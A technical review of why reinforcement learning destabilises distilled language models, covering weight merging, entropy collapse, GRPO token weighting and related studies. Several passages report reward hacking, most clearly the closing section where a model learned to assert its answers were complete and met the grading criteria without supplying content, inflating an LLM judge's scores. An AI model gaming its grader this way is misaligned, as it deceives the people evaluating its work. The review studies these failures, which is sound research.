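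| Stale samples | KL from the sampling policy grows and clipping affects more tokens | One large but useful update | Whether the problem disappears with fresh samples |

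## The view that the starting weights are too specialised

*Balanced Actor Initialization*, published by ByteDance Seed in September 2025, is the most direct study so far of RLHF after distillation. ("Actor" is another word for the policy in PPO.) Zheng and colleagues argue that heavy distillation makes a model's weights so specialised that a few reinforcement learning updates can ruin them. To prevent this, they average the distilled model's weights with those of less specialised models before RLHF starts. All their runs used a learned preference reward.

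### Sequence length collapse and the reward hockey stick

The distilled model wrote long responses when RLHF began. Their mean length fell steeply within the first few steps and never recovered during the 3,000-step run, a pattern called sequence length collapse.

In the reward hockey stick, the reward model's scores fall from their starting level, stay low for a while, and then climb gradually, often to above where they began. Length doesn't recover, but a developer who looked only at the final reward would think the run had gone well.

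Zheng and colleagues trace both problems to what distillation does to the weights. Long training on a teacher's traces makes large, concentrated changes, which in their view leave the model highly sensitive to small further changes. Supervised training doesn't expose this weakness, because the model always trains on the teacher's text. In RLHF it trains on its own text for the first time, and the reward pushes it away from the behaviour it has just learned. They think the model then overcorrects by shortening its responses, because short responses earn reward quickly.

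Proponents of this view cite DeepSeek's R1, where a small amount of long reasoning data before reinforcement learning made training steadier. They think the small amount helped because it left the model balanced, and that extensive distillation goes too far. The right amount of data is hard to know in advance, but averaging weights gives a developer a number to adjust instead.

### How the merge works

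Model merging forms a new model from a weighted average of the parameters of several models with the same architecture. Zheng and colleagues merge twice. They begin by averaging a model fine-tuned to follow instructions with the distilled reasoning model, in equal parts:

$$M_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,M_{\text{instruct}} + 0.5\,M_{\text{reason}}.$$

They then average the result with the original pretrained model, where $\alpha$ is the pretrained model's share:

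$$M_{\text{BAI}} = \alpha\,M_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,M_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Each fine-tuned model therefore has a share of $(1-\alpha)/2$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixture is 50 per cent pretrained, 25 per cent instruction-tuned and 25 per cent reasoning model. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the shares are 10, 45 and 45 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to every parameter. Suppose one is 0.20 in the pretrained model, 0.26 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.60 in the reasoning model. Merging with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $0.10 + 0.065 + 0.15 = 0.315$, and $\alpha = 0.1$ gives about 0.41. Distillation had moved this parameter by 0.40. The merge keeps a quarter of that change at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 45 per cent at $\alpha = 0.1$, so even the most reasoning-heavy mixture in the paper undoes more than half of it.

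Zheng and colleagues describe one run inconsistently. In their discussion of the reward curves, they say the $\alpha = 0.5$ model merges only the pretrained and reasoning models, which would make it half reasoning model instead of a quarter.

### The experiment and its scores

The model was ByteDance's Seed-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. Each PPO step used 4,096 prompts with one response each, split into eight smaller batches for updating. Most runs lasted 1,600 steps. The run without merging and the run at $\alpha = 0.6$ continued to 3,000, but all benchmark scores come from step 1,600.

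The table compares the merged model with three alternatives. "Other eight" is the average without Arena-Hard, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | All nine tests | Arena-Hard | Other eight | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, then RLHF | 51.3 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 18.7 | 80.9 |
| Distillation only | 53.6 | 34.6 | 55.9 | 17.3 | 77.6 |
| Distillation, then RLHF | 51.5 | 16.0 | 55.9 | 17.7 | 77.5 |
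| Merging ($\alpha = 0.1$), then RLHF | 55.2 | 35.9 | 57.6 | 21.3 | 81.0 |

RLHF without merging lowered the distilled model's overall score by two points, and merging more than recovered the loss. The whole loss came from Arena-Hard. The average of the other eight tests did not change, and the two mathematics scores, AIME and MATH, barely changed. If the collapse in length had destroyed the model's ability to reason, the damage should have appeared in those two scores.

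The paper's printed examples don't show it either. One is a multiple-choice question about the philosopher Charles Stevenson's view of moral disagreement. The instruction-tuned and distilled models both answered incorrectly, while the distilled model after unmerged RLHF answered correctly but called him Robert. The other is about how many land cards belong in a 99-card deck, and the same model gave a full derivation and checked its result. Two examples can't settle much, but the model doesn't appear to have stopped reasoning in either.

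The merged model's gains are also hard to attribute. Its MATH score of 81.0 is almost identical to that of the instruction-tuned model after RLHF, which supplies 45 per cent of its weights. Some of the improvement may come from mixing in a model that was better at mathematics. The four-point gain on AIME amounts to 0.6 of a problem on what Zheng and colleagues describe as a 15-problem test. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the merged model's lead of 1.3 points over distillation alone is within sampling error. The table gives no score for the merged model before RLHF, so it can't show whether RLHF improved the model.

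It is also odd for a distilled reasoning model to do worse at mathematics than an instruction-tuned one. Even DeepSeek's smallest distilled model scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, well above anything in the table. The two companies' test conditions may differ, but ByteDance's distilled model seems to have gained much less from distillation than DeepSeek's did, and it may not be typical.

### The ratio with the best scores is not the one with the steadiest length

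Zheng and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$, and all of them reduced or removed the early collapse in response length. Near the middle of the range, at 0.5 and 0.6, responses also grew steadily longer during training, which the researchers take as the sign of a healthy run. However, their main scores come from $\alpha = 0.1$, the most reasoning-heavy ratio they tried, which they say inherits some instability from the distilled model.

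The last column of this table averages the six tests with reported results for every ratio. It excludes AIME, MATH and the programming test.

| Starting model | Reasoning model's share | Arena-Hard | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5% | 11.5 | 48.7 |
| Merged, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 20% | 20.7 | 51.0 |
| Merged, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 25% | 25.2 | 51.7 |
| Merged, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 40% | 33.3 | 53.4 |
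| Merged, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 45% | 35.9 | 54.2 |
| Distilled, no merging | 100% | 16.0 | 50.2 |
| Distilled, no RLHF | 100% | 34.6 | 53.2 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, response length is steady, but the Arena-Hard score is 25.2, compared with 34.6 without RLHF. Only the ratios 0.1 and 0.2 beat distillation alone on the six-test average. Zheng and colleagues argue that models trained at the balanced ratios are learning in a healthier way and should do better with longer training. They trained the $\alpha = 0.6$ model for another 1,400 steps, which could have tested this, but they report only that its responses kept getting longer.

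Growing output length is weak evidence that training is going well. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a 2026 study of RLHF on Qwen3-8B, reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the model's average Arena-Hard response from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and classifies this as severe reward hacking. A modified reward raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average response of 1,178 tokens. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), reasoning traces grew during RLHF even though the judge was given only the final answer, and NVIDIA added a penalty to remove what it considered redundant thinking. Both results come from training with preference rewards.

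The results across merging ratios do give one good argument for Zheng and colleagues. Arena-Hard scores mostly rise with the reasoning model's share, from 11.5 at 5 per cent to 35.9 at 45 per cent, and then drop to 16.0 at 100 per cent. If RLHF had affected all these starting points alike, the unmerged model should have scored near the top. Something went wrong in that run that did not go wrong at $\alpha = 0.1$.

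The ratios can't show which part of the merge prevented it. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the pretrained model contributes very little, and most of the change comes from the equal mix of the two fine-tuned models. There is no run at $\alpha = 0$, which would leave the pretrained model out. If that run had trained just as well, the second merge would be unnecessary and the case for preserving pretrained knowledge would lose its main support.

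The KL measurements also fit the theory poorly. Zheng and colleagues recorded staleness, the policy's KL divergence from the version that produced the samples. Staleness was steadiest at $\alpha = 0.1$ and spiked most often at $\alpha = 0.9$. If specialised weights are more brittle, the order should be reversed. They attribute the steadiness to specialised reasoning patterns, which they say make a policy's behaviour consistent. This is nearly the opposite of their explanation for the collapse.

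Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, and Zheng and colleagues report one run per setting. But the effect on length is probably real, because nine separate merged runs changed length in the same direction. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring ratios could easily be noise, since the Arena-Hard score rises from 16.0 at $\alpha = 0.7$ to 20.3 at 0.8, then falls to 11.5 at 0.9.

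### The reward model and the critic

Zheng and colleagues observed the hockey stick when they initialised both the policy and the reward model from the distilled model. They don't say whether the merged runs kept that reward model or used one built from merged weights. If the reward model changed too, either change could explain the smoother reward curves.

PPO's value model, or critic, also started from a reward model. Its estimates matter a great deal at their setting of $\lambda = 0.95$. PPO computes a token's advantage by adding up the later changes in the critic's estimates, each multiplied by 0.95 for every token of distance. The actual reward arrives only at the end, so for a token 100 places earlier it has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent. Nearly all the rest of the signal comes from the critic.

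A reward model learns to score finished responses, so a critic copied from it may judge half-written ones badly. If its estimates fall as a response goes on, training penalises each extra token and the policy learns to stop early. Response length would then collapse within the first steps, before the critic had time to improve. A bad critic can't fully explain the collapse, because the merged runs used the same $\lambda$. But merging may have protected the policy from a bad critic without fixing any brittleness in the starting weights. A run at $\lambda = 1$ would help to show whether the critic or the starting weights were responsible. DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics gives some reason to try it, because PPO did much better at $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.95.

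The reference model may have changed as well. Zheng and colleagues give no KL coefficient, but if the run had a KL penalty and followed the usual practice, the merged model would have been both the starting point and the reference. In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues show that in preference training, which SFT checkpoint fills both roles substantially affects the final result, and that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often a poor choice.

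The reward curves also need care, because Zheng and colleagues plot reward separately for responses of 0 to 100 tokens, 100 to 200 tokens and so on, up to 2,000. They show no curve for the whole batch and nothing for longer responses, although DeepSeek's mathematics samples for distillation averaged about 6,100 tokens. When response lengths change, the average reward within a band can fall without any response getting worse. Suppose answers to easy prompts score 3 and run to 1,050 tokens, while answers to hard prompts score 1 and run to 2,600. If every response then shrinks by 60 per cent and keeps its score, the answers to hard prompts are 1,040 tokens long, and the average in the band from 1,000 to 1,100 drops from 3 to 1. Responses moving between bands in this way could explain some of the hockey stick's initial decline.

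Zheng and colleagues say the policy shortens its responses to get higher rewards, yet they report that rewards fall at the same time. Both can be true if short responses score better overall while the average within each band declines. Checking this would require the missing batch-wide curve.

They describe this shortening as reward hacking, but they infer this rather than measure it. Some circumstantial evidence supports them, since reward often ended above its starting level while Arena-Hard scores halved. Scoring the answers with a second reward model kept out of training, or reading the highest-scoring short answers, would give better evidence. They also don't say whether the reward model scored the reasoning trace or only the final answer, which affects how much reward a policy could gain by cutting its reasoning.

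A faulty reward can cause a similar collapse without heavy distillation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO training on a single problem, where a reward meant to be verifiable favoured bare final answers. Mean length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, mostly in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0 to 48.4 per cent. Training on one example is artificial, but it shows that a steep early fall in length isn't specific to brittle weights.

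### Merging in other training pipelines

Other developers had merged models before reinforcement learning, usually for other reasons. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) provides the closest support for the stability claim. When training its code specialist, Cohere found that reinforcement learning from a merged checkpoint was "strictly more stable" and gave better results than starting from an individual one. The reward combined the share of unit tests passed with preference pairs about code style. Cohere also merged specialists back towards their base model to recover lost skills, and it ran RLHF after all merging was complete. But Command A is not a distilled reasoning model, and Cohere published no figures for the stability comparison and used two other stabilising techniques in the same stage.

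The pipeline in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) is more like ByteDance's. Its developers fine-tuned a very large model on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, merged the result with ordinary instruction-tuned checkpoints and then applied reinforcement learning. The merge resembles ByteDance's first one, but there is no second merge with the pretrained model. The developers describe merging as a way to combine skills, so their work shows that reinforcement learning from a merged model can work at scale, but not that training would have failed without the merge. Meituan merges later. In *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), it trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning, because mixing the domains in one run had been unstable, and then merged them before a general reinforcement learning stage.

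*ORBIT* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, though it involves no reward model. It started the student in on-policy distillation from either an average of several models or the last model from a sequence of reinforcement learning stages. The averaged model agreed with its teachers more often at the start and had a lower per-token divergence from them during training.

Merging can also give poor results. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports that standard methods for merging reasoning models with models specialised in other fields can cause performance to collapse. It links reasoning to weights with small gradients, which a merging method may treat as unimportant. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites work on vision-language models in which merging and other hybrid methods did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

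Merging is cheap to try. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) spent under five minutes and about 25 US cents per model on finding a merge ratio and applying it. They had fine-tuned OpenThinker 7B, a model distilled from R1, on human-written summaries that contained no reasoning. The model stopped writing reasoning traces, and its average on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 46.9 to 20.0. Averaging its weights with those of the original distilled model restored the traces in every case and raised the benchmark average to 45.0. However, they did no reinforcement learning afterwards, and their merge moved the weights towards the reasoning model, whereas ByteDance's moves them away. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that averaging can restore behaviour that fine-tuning has removed.

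Feng and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on summaries without merging, using each model's own judgments as the reward. The summary scores of the two distilled models fell from 83.8 to 30.9 and from 78.3 to 40.8 in 100 steps, while Olmo 3, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, stayed at about 89. The brittleness ByteDance describes probably doesn't explain these falls. Updates that wrecked the weights should also have damaged the models' other abilities, but both distilled models kept writing reasoning traces, and their averages on the unrelated benchmarks rose slightly. Feng and colleagues attribute the falls to the reward, because both models often failed to prefer the human summaries to their own, or gave grades that the software couldn't read.

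### Brittle weights or rigid ones

Zheng and colleagues publish no measurements of gradients, curvature or distance from the pretrained weights, so their theory about the weights rests on how the runs turned out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured some of these in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They fine-tuned one version of the 4-billion-parameter model EvoLM-4B on mathematics for 2 passes and another for 32, then trained each with GRPO using verifiable rewards. The scores average each version's results on mathematics and general tests.

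| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, merged half and half with the pretrained model | – | 17.0 |
| The same merge, with selected neurons reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The neuron reset restores the pretrained values of a small set of neurons that contribute most to over-confident predictions. Most of the recovery came from the merge. In the last row, the model that started lowest finished highest, so a score before reinforcement learning can be misleading. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal with verifiable rewards, in experiments that included DeepSeek's distilled models. It attributes the reversal to a mismatch between the text in the fine-tuning data and the text the model later generates, and reweights that data instead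 of merging.

Liu and colleagues found much larger weight changes after 32 passes than after 2, with sharp spikes in a small subset of parameters. This is the sort of over-specialisation that ByteDance proposed, but the consequences were different. The over-trained model had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, but its weights moved less and its reward improved less. Liu and colleagues call it rigid, but it didn't collapse, and reinforcement learning still raised its average by almost five points.

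A steep and uneven loss surface could make a model either hard to change with reinforcement learning or easy to ruin with a few updates. Successive updates may cancel each other out, which looks like rigidity, or one may overshoot badly, which looks like collapse. Nobody has shown that the ByteDance model was in such a region of the loss surface.

The number of fine-tuning passes also matters. Thirty-two is extreme. DeepSeek trained its distilled models for only two or three, about as many as the version that Liu and colleagues treat as healthy, although passes over different datasets aren't equivalent. *Ring-lite* (2025) reports that when distilled models were trained with verifiable rewards, their reward collapsed and never recovered, and that the collapse came sooner in models fine-tuned for more passes on long reasoning traces.

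In both studies the heavily fine-tuned models had also become less random. Liu and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. Merging with the pretrained model both raises entropy and shrinks the weight changes, so its success can't show whether low entropy or large weight changes had been hindering reinforcement learning.

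## The view that distillation leaves too little randomness

Training a model many times on the same reasoning traces makes its choice of next token much less random. *Ring-lite*, a 2025 report by Inclusion AI's Ling Team, attributes reward collapse in distilled models to this loss of randomness and to large swings in response length. All of the team's runs used verifiable rewards.

The team claims that each additional pass (epoch) over the teacher's traces lowers policy entropy, and that models with lower entropy suffer reward collapse sooner. The mechanism is plausible, since GRPO learns little from a group of near-identical responses.

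### The epoch experiment

The team tested Ring-lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, of which 2.75 billion are active for each token, and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It trained both to imitate the same long traces, about two-thirds mathematics and a quarter code. It saved checkpoints after different numbers of passes over the traces, then trained each checkpoint with reinforcement learning. Each score below is the average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The "before" column is the published result minus the published gain.

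| Model | Passes | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 1 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 10.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 3 | 43.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 5 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 5.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 9 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 0.1 |
| Ring-lite | 1 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 3.0 |
| Ring-lite | 5 | 42.2 | 50.9 | 8.8 |
| Ring-lite | 7 | 45.8 | 53.1 | 7.3 |
| Ring-lite | 9 | 45.1 | 53.1 | 7.9 |

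On the Qwen model, the gain from reinforcement learning nearly disappears by the ninth pass. This is partly expected, since a model that starts 24 points higher has less room to improve. But the three-pass model started almost 8 points behind the nine-pass model and finished 3 points ahead, so limited room for improvement doesn't fully explain the nine-pass model's small gain.

The Ring-lite results give this view much weaker support. The models with seven and nine passes ended with nearly equal scores, 53.07 and 53.05, and the nine-pass model gained slightly more. The smallest gain came after a single pass, when entropy should have been highest. The team still reports that nine-pass runs became unstable late in training. The published scores may come from checkpoints saved before that happened. If so, the instability is real, but a developer can avoid any loss in performance by stopping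 in time.

How soon a run collapses can also be a misleading measure. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), a study of reusing old samples in GRPO, points out that a run can seem to collapse later just because it learns more slowly, so it compares runs at equal training scores instead of equal step counts. The reverse problem affects the Ling Team's comparison, because a nine-pass model starts much closer to its best score and may reach the end of useful training earlier for that reason alone.

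The team advises choosing the checkpoint by its entropy instead of its validation score, and found that values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. Below that range the model explored too little to learn harder problems, and above it training was slow and ended worse. Other researchers have also found that a middle checkpoint, or an early one, beats the last:

- *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained screen-navigation agents from checkpoints of one to five passes. The one-pass model began with a low reward and finished with the highest.
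- *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) compared checkpoints of 4 to 14 passes. Those with 8 and 10 did best after GRPO and had moderate entropy. After 4 passes the model was too uncertain, and after 12 or 14 its entropy fell almost to zero as it generated.
- *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used on-policy distillation as the later stage. The student's entropy fell from 0.294 after 25 steps of SFT to 0.195 after 150 and 0.151 after 250, but the best final result was already available at 150.

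The best number of passes ranges from one to ten across these experiments, so the best number for one pipeline is a poor guide for another. The 0.3–0.5 entropy range doesn't transfer well either, since the two-pass model that Liu and colleagues treat as healthy had an entropy of 0.184. Measured entropy depends on the prompts, the sampling temperature and the positions included in the average, so a developer would need to find the right range again for each setup.

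### Response length and C3PO

The team's other cause is a feature of GRPO. In the standard formula, the loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over the $K$ responses in the group, so one token of response $y_i$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{|y_i|}.$$

Take a group of two responses, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000. Each token in the short response has a weight of 0.0005, and each token in the long one has 0.00005. The two responses count equally as wholes, but a token in the short one counts ten times as much. GRPO therefore reinforces short correct answers strongly, token for token, and discourages long failed attempts only weakly. (Some RLHF recipes avoid the choice of token weights by treating the whole response as one unit.)

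Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch removes this bias. Every token then has a weight of 1/11,000, and the long response supplies 91 per cent of the update. But the divisor changes from step to step. If the next batch contains only 2,000 tokens, each counts 5.5 times as much as a token in the previous batch, and the update is noisier because it averages over fewer tokens. The Ling Team observed that response lengths varied widely between steps, the gradient norm rose and sometimes spiked, and the reward then collapsed.

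Its remedy is C3PO (Constrained Contextual Computation Policy Optimization), which fixes the number of tokens behind each update:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 512 prompts.
2. The verifier scores them, and the software computes each response's advantage from its full group of 16.
3. The software selects responses one after another until their combined length reaches the budget of 409,600 tokens.
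4. It cuts any excess tokens, so that the total is exactly 409,600.
5. It adds up the usual clipped GRPO terms for the selected tokens and divides by 409,600.

C3PO gives every token the same weight at every training step. It calculates each group's baseline before selecting responses to fit the token budget, so even a response that is left out counts toward the baseline. But the number of separate rewards behind an update can still vary tenfold, because the budget holds about 410 responses of 1,000 tokens or 41 of 10,000.

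The published settings are also hard to reconcile. A batch of 8,192 responses averaging 8,000 tokens would contain about 66 million tokens, and a budget of 409,600 tokens would discard more than 99 per cent of them. The budget may apply separately to each of the 256 processors, which would bring the total to about 105 million tokens.

Response length, gradient norm and reward were all steadier with C3PO than with GRPO on both models. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the fixed token count, because the team counts the choice of a high-entropy checkpoint as part of C3PO, and the full loss contains an entropy bonus.

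Length swings can also be a symptom of another problem. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a very long NVIDIA training run on DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with verifiable rewards. Response length suddenly jumped at one stage, mainly because the model had started repeating its answer without stopping. NVIDIA dealt with this by penalising responses that didn't end properly, which changed the reward but not the token weights.

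### Ways of keeping entropy up

Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning even without prior distillation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, with GRPO and verifiable mathematics rewards. Its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero.

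They explain this by estimating how each token's update changes entropy. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. Rewarding the likely token narrows the distribution, and rewarding the unlikely one widens it. Penalties have the opposite effects. The narrowing updates outweighed the widening ones throughout early training, as one would expect when a policy mostly samples tokens it already gives high probability and is rewarded for some of them.

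The simplest countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the entropy to the objective. Ring-lite used a coefficient of 0.0005. But the bonus rewards uncertainty of any kind, including uncertainty between a sensible word and nonsense. When Xu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, while responses became much longer.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changes the clipping instead. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts the growth of rare tokens, while the probability of common ones can rise to 1. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and sets the upper one separately. With an upper value of 0.28, the rare token can reach 0.0128, and with the 0.4 that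 NVIDIA used, it can reach 0.014. Measurements by Xu and colleagues support this explanation, since most updates that hit the upper limit would have raised entropy. DAPO also drops prompts on which every response succeeds or every response fails, because they provide no signal.

A higher sampling temperature makes the responses in a group more varied. NVIDIA found that sampling at 1.2 raised entropy at the start but only delayed its decline, so it combined the high temperature with DAPO's clipping and a small KL penalty.

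The last option is to update only once per batch of fresh samples, which researchers call strictly on-policy training. GRPO often splits a batch into several parts and updates on each in turn, so the later updates use stale samples. With a single update, clipping never occurs, so DAPO's higher clipping limit has no effect.

Xu and colleagues compared most of these methods on two pretrained models. The averages cover six mathematics tests. The last column gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts.

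| Method | Entropy during training (7B) | Average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average, Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Falls to near zero | 45.5 | 44.8 | 59.8 |
| Entropy bonus | Grows out of control | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Falls less, but oscillates | 49.8 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Falls to near zero | 50.1 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
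| OPEFO, one update per batch | Steady | 52.4 | 51.9 | 62.4 |

GRPO with one update per batch lost entropy as fast as ordinary GRPO, yet it scored about five points higher on both models. It also beat the two methods that preserved entropy, and solved more AIME problems within 32 attempts than either. If low entropy stopped a model from finding new solutions, this method should have been among the worst. The single-update runs also used a higher learning rate, so fresh samples may not explain the whole improvement.

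OPEFO, the researchers' own method, provides the best evidence on the other side. It strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two cancel out. If the lowering updates in a batch add up to 3 and the raising ones to 1, it multiplies them by 0.5 and 1.5, so both come to 1.5. OPEFO updates once per batch, and it beat GRPO with the same single update by about two points on each model, so steady entropy seems to help somewhat. But Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the same tests, which inflates every method's score and hides any late collapse.

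### Whether low entropy causes the collapse

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) ran an epoch experiment with three random seeds per checkpoint. They fine-tuned two code models on short reasoning traces written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied GRPO with a reward for passing every test. "Peak" is the highest percentage of problems a model solved within ten attempts at any point during reinforcement learning.

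| Passes | Qwen 3B entropy | Qwen 3B peak | DeepSeek 6.7B entropy | DeepSeek 6.7B peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 80.6 | 0.399 | 86.1 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 75.0 | 0.274 | 89.1 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 67.1 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 60.8 | 0.285 | 88.1 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 48.1 | 0.185 | 88.8 |

Longer fine-tuning badly damaged the Qwen model, even though it had raised the single-attempt score before reinforcement learning from 15.1 to 18.7 per cent. The DeepSeek model lost more than half its entropy without harm. Even on Qwen, the number of fine-tuning passes predicts the outcome better than entropy does. The model with 3.8 passes had higher entropy than the models with 1.9 and 2.9, but its final score was lower than both of theirs.

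Aphale and Liu explain the difference between the two models by how often they succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all eight responses in a group earn the same reward is

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8.$$

At DeepSeek's success rate of 41.3 per cent, only 1.5 per cent of groups give GRPO no learning signal. The most heavily trained Qwen model started at 18.7 per cent, where 19 per cent of groups give no signal, and then fell to 2 per cent, where 85 per cent give none. More than half of all groups give no signal once $p$ drops below 8.3 per cent, and doubling the group size to 16 only lowers that threshold to 4.2 per cent.

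This view explains well why a collapsed model doesn't recover, but not why it collapsed. Four-fifths of the groups still provided a signal when training began, and a missing signal should leave a model unchanged rather than make it worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay and leftover optimiser momentum degraded the model further, but they didn't test this.

Aphale and Liu tried to restore the lost entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token in the vocabulary. Before reinforcement learning, the smoothed model solved 60 per cent of problems in one attempt, far more than any other checkpoint. During reinforcement learning it never solved more than 21.4 per cent within ten attempts, the worst result in the study. The vanishing signal can't explain this, because at a 60 per cent success rate fewer than 2 per cent of groups should have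 tied rewards. The experiment used a single seed, but it shows that adding randomness indiscriminately can do serious harm. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient. Their result supports the claim that it isn't sufficient, but the single-update runs by Xu and colleagues make it doubtful that entropy is necessary.

High starting entropy doesn't guarantee stability either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a code-editing model whose entropy fell from 0.42, well inside the range that the Ling Team recommends, to 0.03 in 30 steps. Its outputs shrank to about four tokens, which at least didn't make the code worse. The collection attributes this to a pass-or-fail reward that the model almost never earned, combined with clipping that had equal upper and lower limits, so nothing counteracted the fall in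 entropy. This looks a lot like sequence length collapse, and it came from a task that was too hard for the model.

Two models can also start reinforcement learning with similar entropy and then train differently. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared two 4-billion-parameter agents, one fine-tuned only on an agent's actions and the other also on what the environment returned. They began GRPO with similar reward and entropy. The agent trained on both then earned more reward, and its entropy kept rising late in training while the other's fell. The agents therefore already differed after fine-tuning in a way that average entropy didn't capture.

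*RAGEN-2* (2026) offers a reason why the average can mislead. It splits the variety in a model's reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies when the prompt stays the same, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much it depends on the prompt. When a model produces many different-looking traces that have little to do with the prompt, entropy stays high but $I(X;Z)$ is low. $I(X;Z)$ tracked task performance much more closely than entropy did.

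A fall in entropy is therefore better treated as a warning of collapse than as proof of it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, states that "policy convergence and entropy collapse are not the same event" and intervenes only when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. It then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. This avoids the drawbacks of a permanent bonus but relies on a trustworthy reward. With a learned reward model, reward can keep rising while the policy collapses onto an exploit, in which case the rule would never trigger.

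### When a judge or reward model gives the score

The signal vanishes only when rewards tie exactly, which is common with rewards of 0 or 1 but rare with a reward model's scores. If a low-entropy policy writes 16 near-copies of an answer, their scores will differ slightly for reasons that have little to do with quality, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation will turn those differences into full-sized advantages. Low entropy in RLHF would then make updates noisy instead of eliminating them, though none of these studies measured this effect. Ties also can't explain ByteDance's collapse in response length, because its PPO runs sampled only one response per prompt. Low entropy could still have made it harder for the policy to find better responses.

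The nearest test is *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to judge health and science answers against weighted criteria. Its students were ordinary instruction-tuned models, not distilled reasoning models. As with verifiable rewards, longer SFT on the teacher's answers led to lower final scores on held-out health questions for two of the three students. Runs that started from SFT were also more prone to collapse than runs that started from on-policy distillation, which left the student with higher entropy.

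To test whether entropy was responsible, Wang and colleagues sampled the teacher's answers at a higher temperature and trained a student on those. The student's entropy rose, but its reward after 200 steps of reinforcement learning was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for the student trained on the standard answers and 0.776 for the student from on-policy distillation. The higher temperature closed only part of the entropy gap, so the experiment doesn't rule entropy out, but it suggests that something else about on-policy distillation matters more. The most likely candidate is that the student trains on text it generates itself.

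The worst failure in these runs probably came more from what the student had copied than from how random it was. On science questions, the model that started from SFT increasingly wrote that its answer was complete and met the criteria, without supplying the content. By step 600, a phrase search flagged such claims in 75.2 per cent of its responses, compared with 1.7 per cent for the model that started from on-policy distillation. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses under instructions to ignore these claims, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues had told the teacher to maximise its score when it wrote the SFT answers, and they suspect the student learned the habit from those answers before the judge began to reward it.

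## The view that the reward model is the weak point

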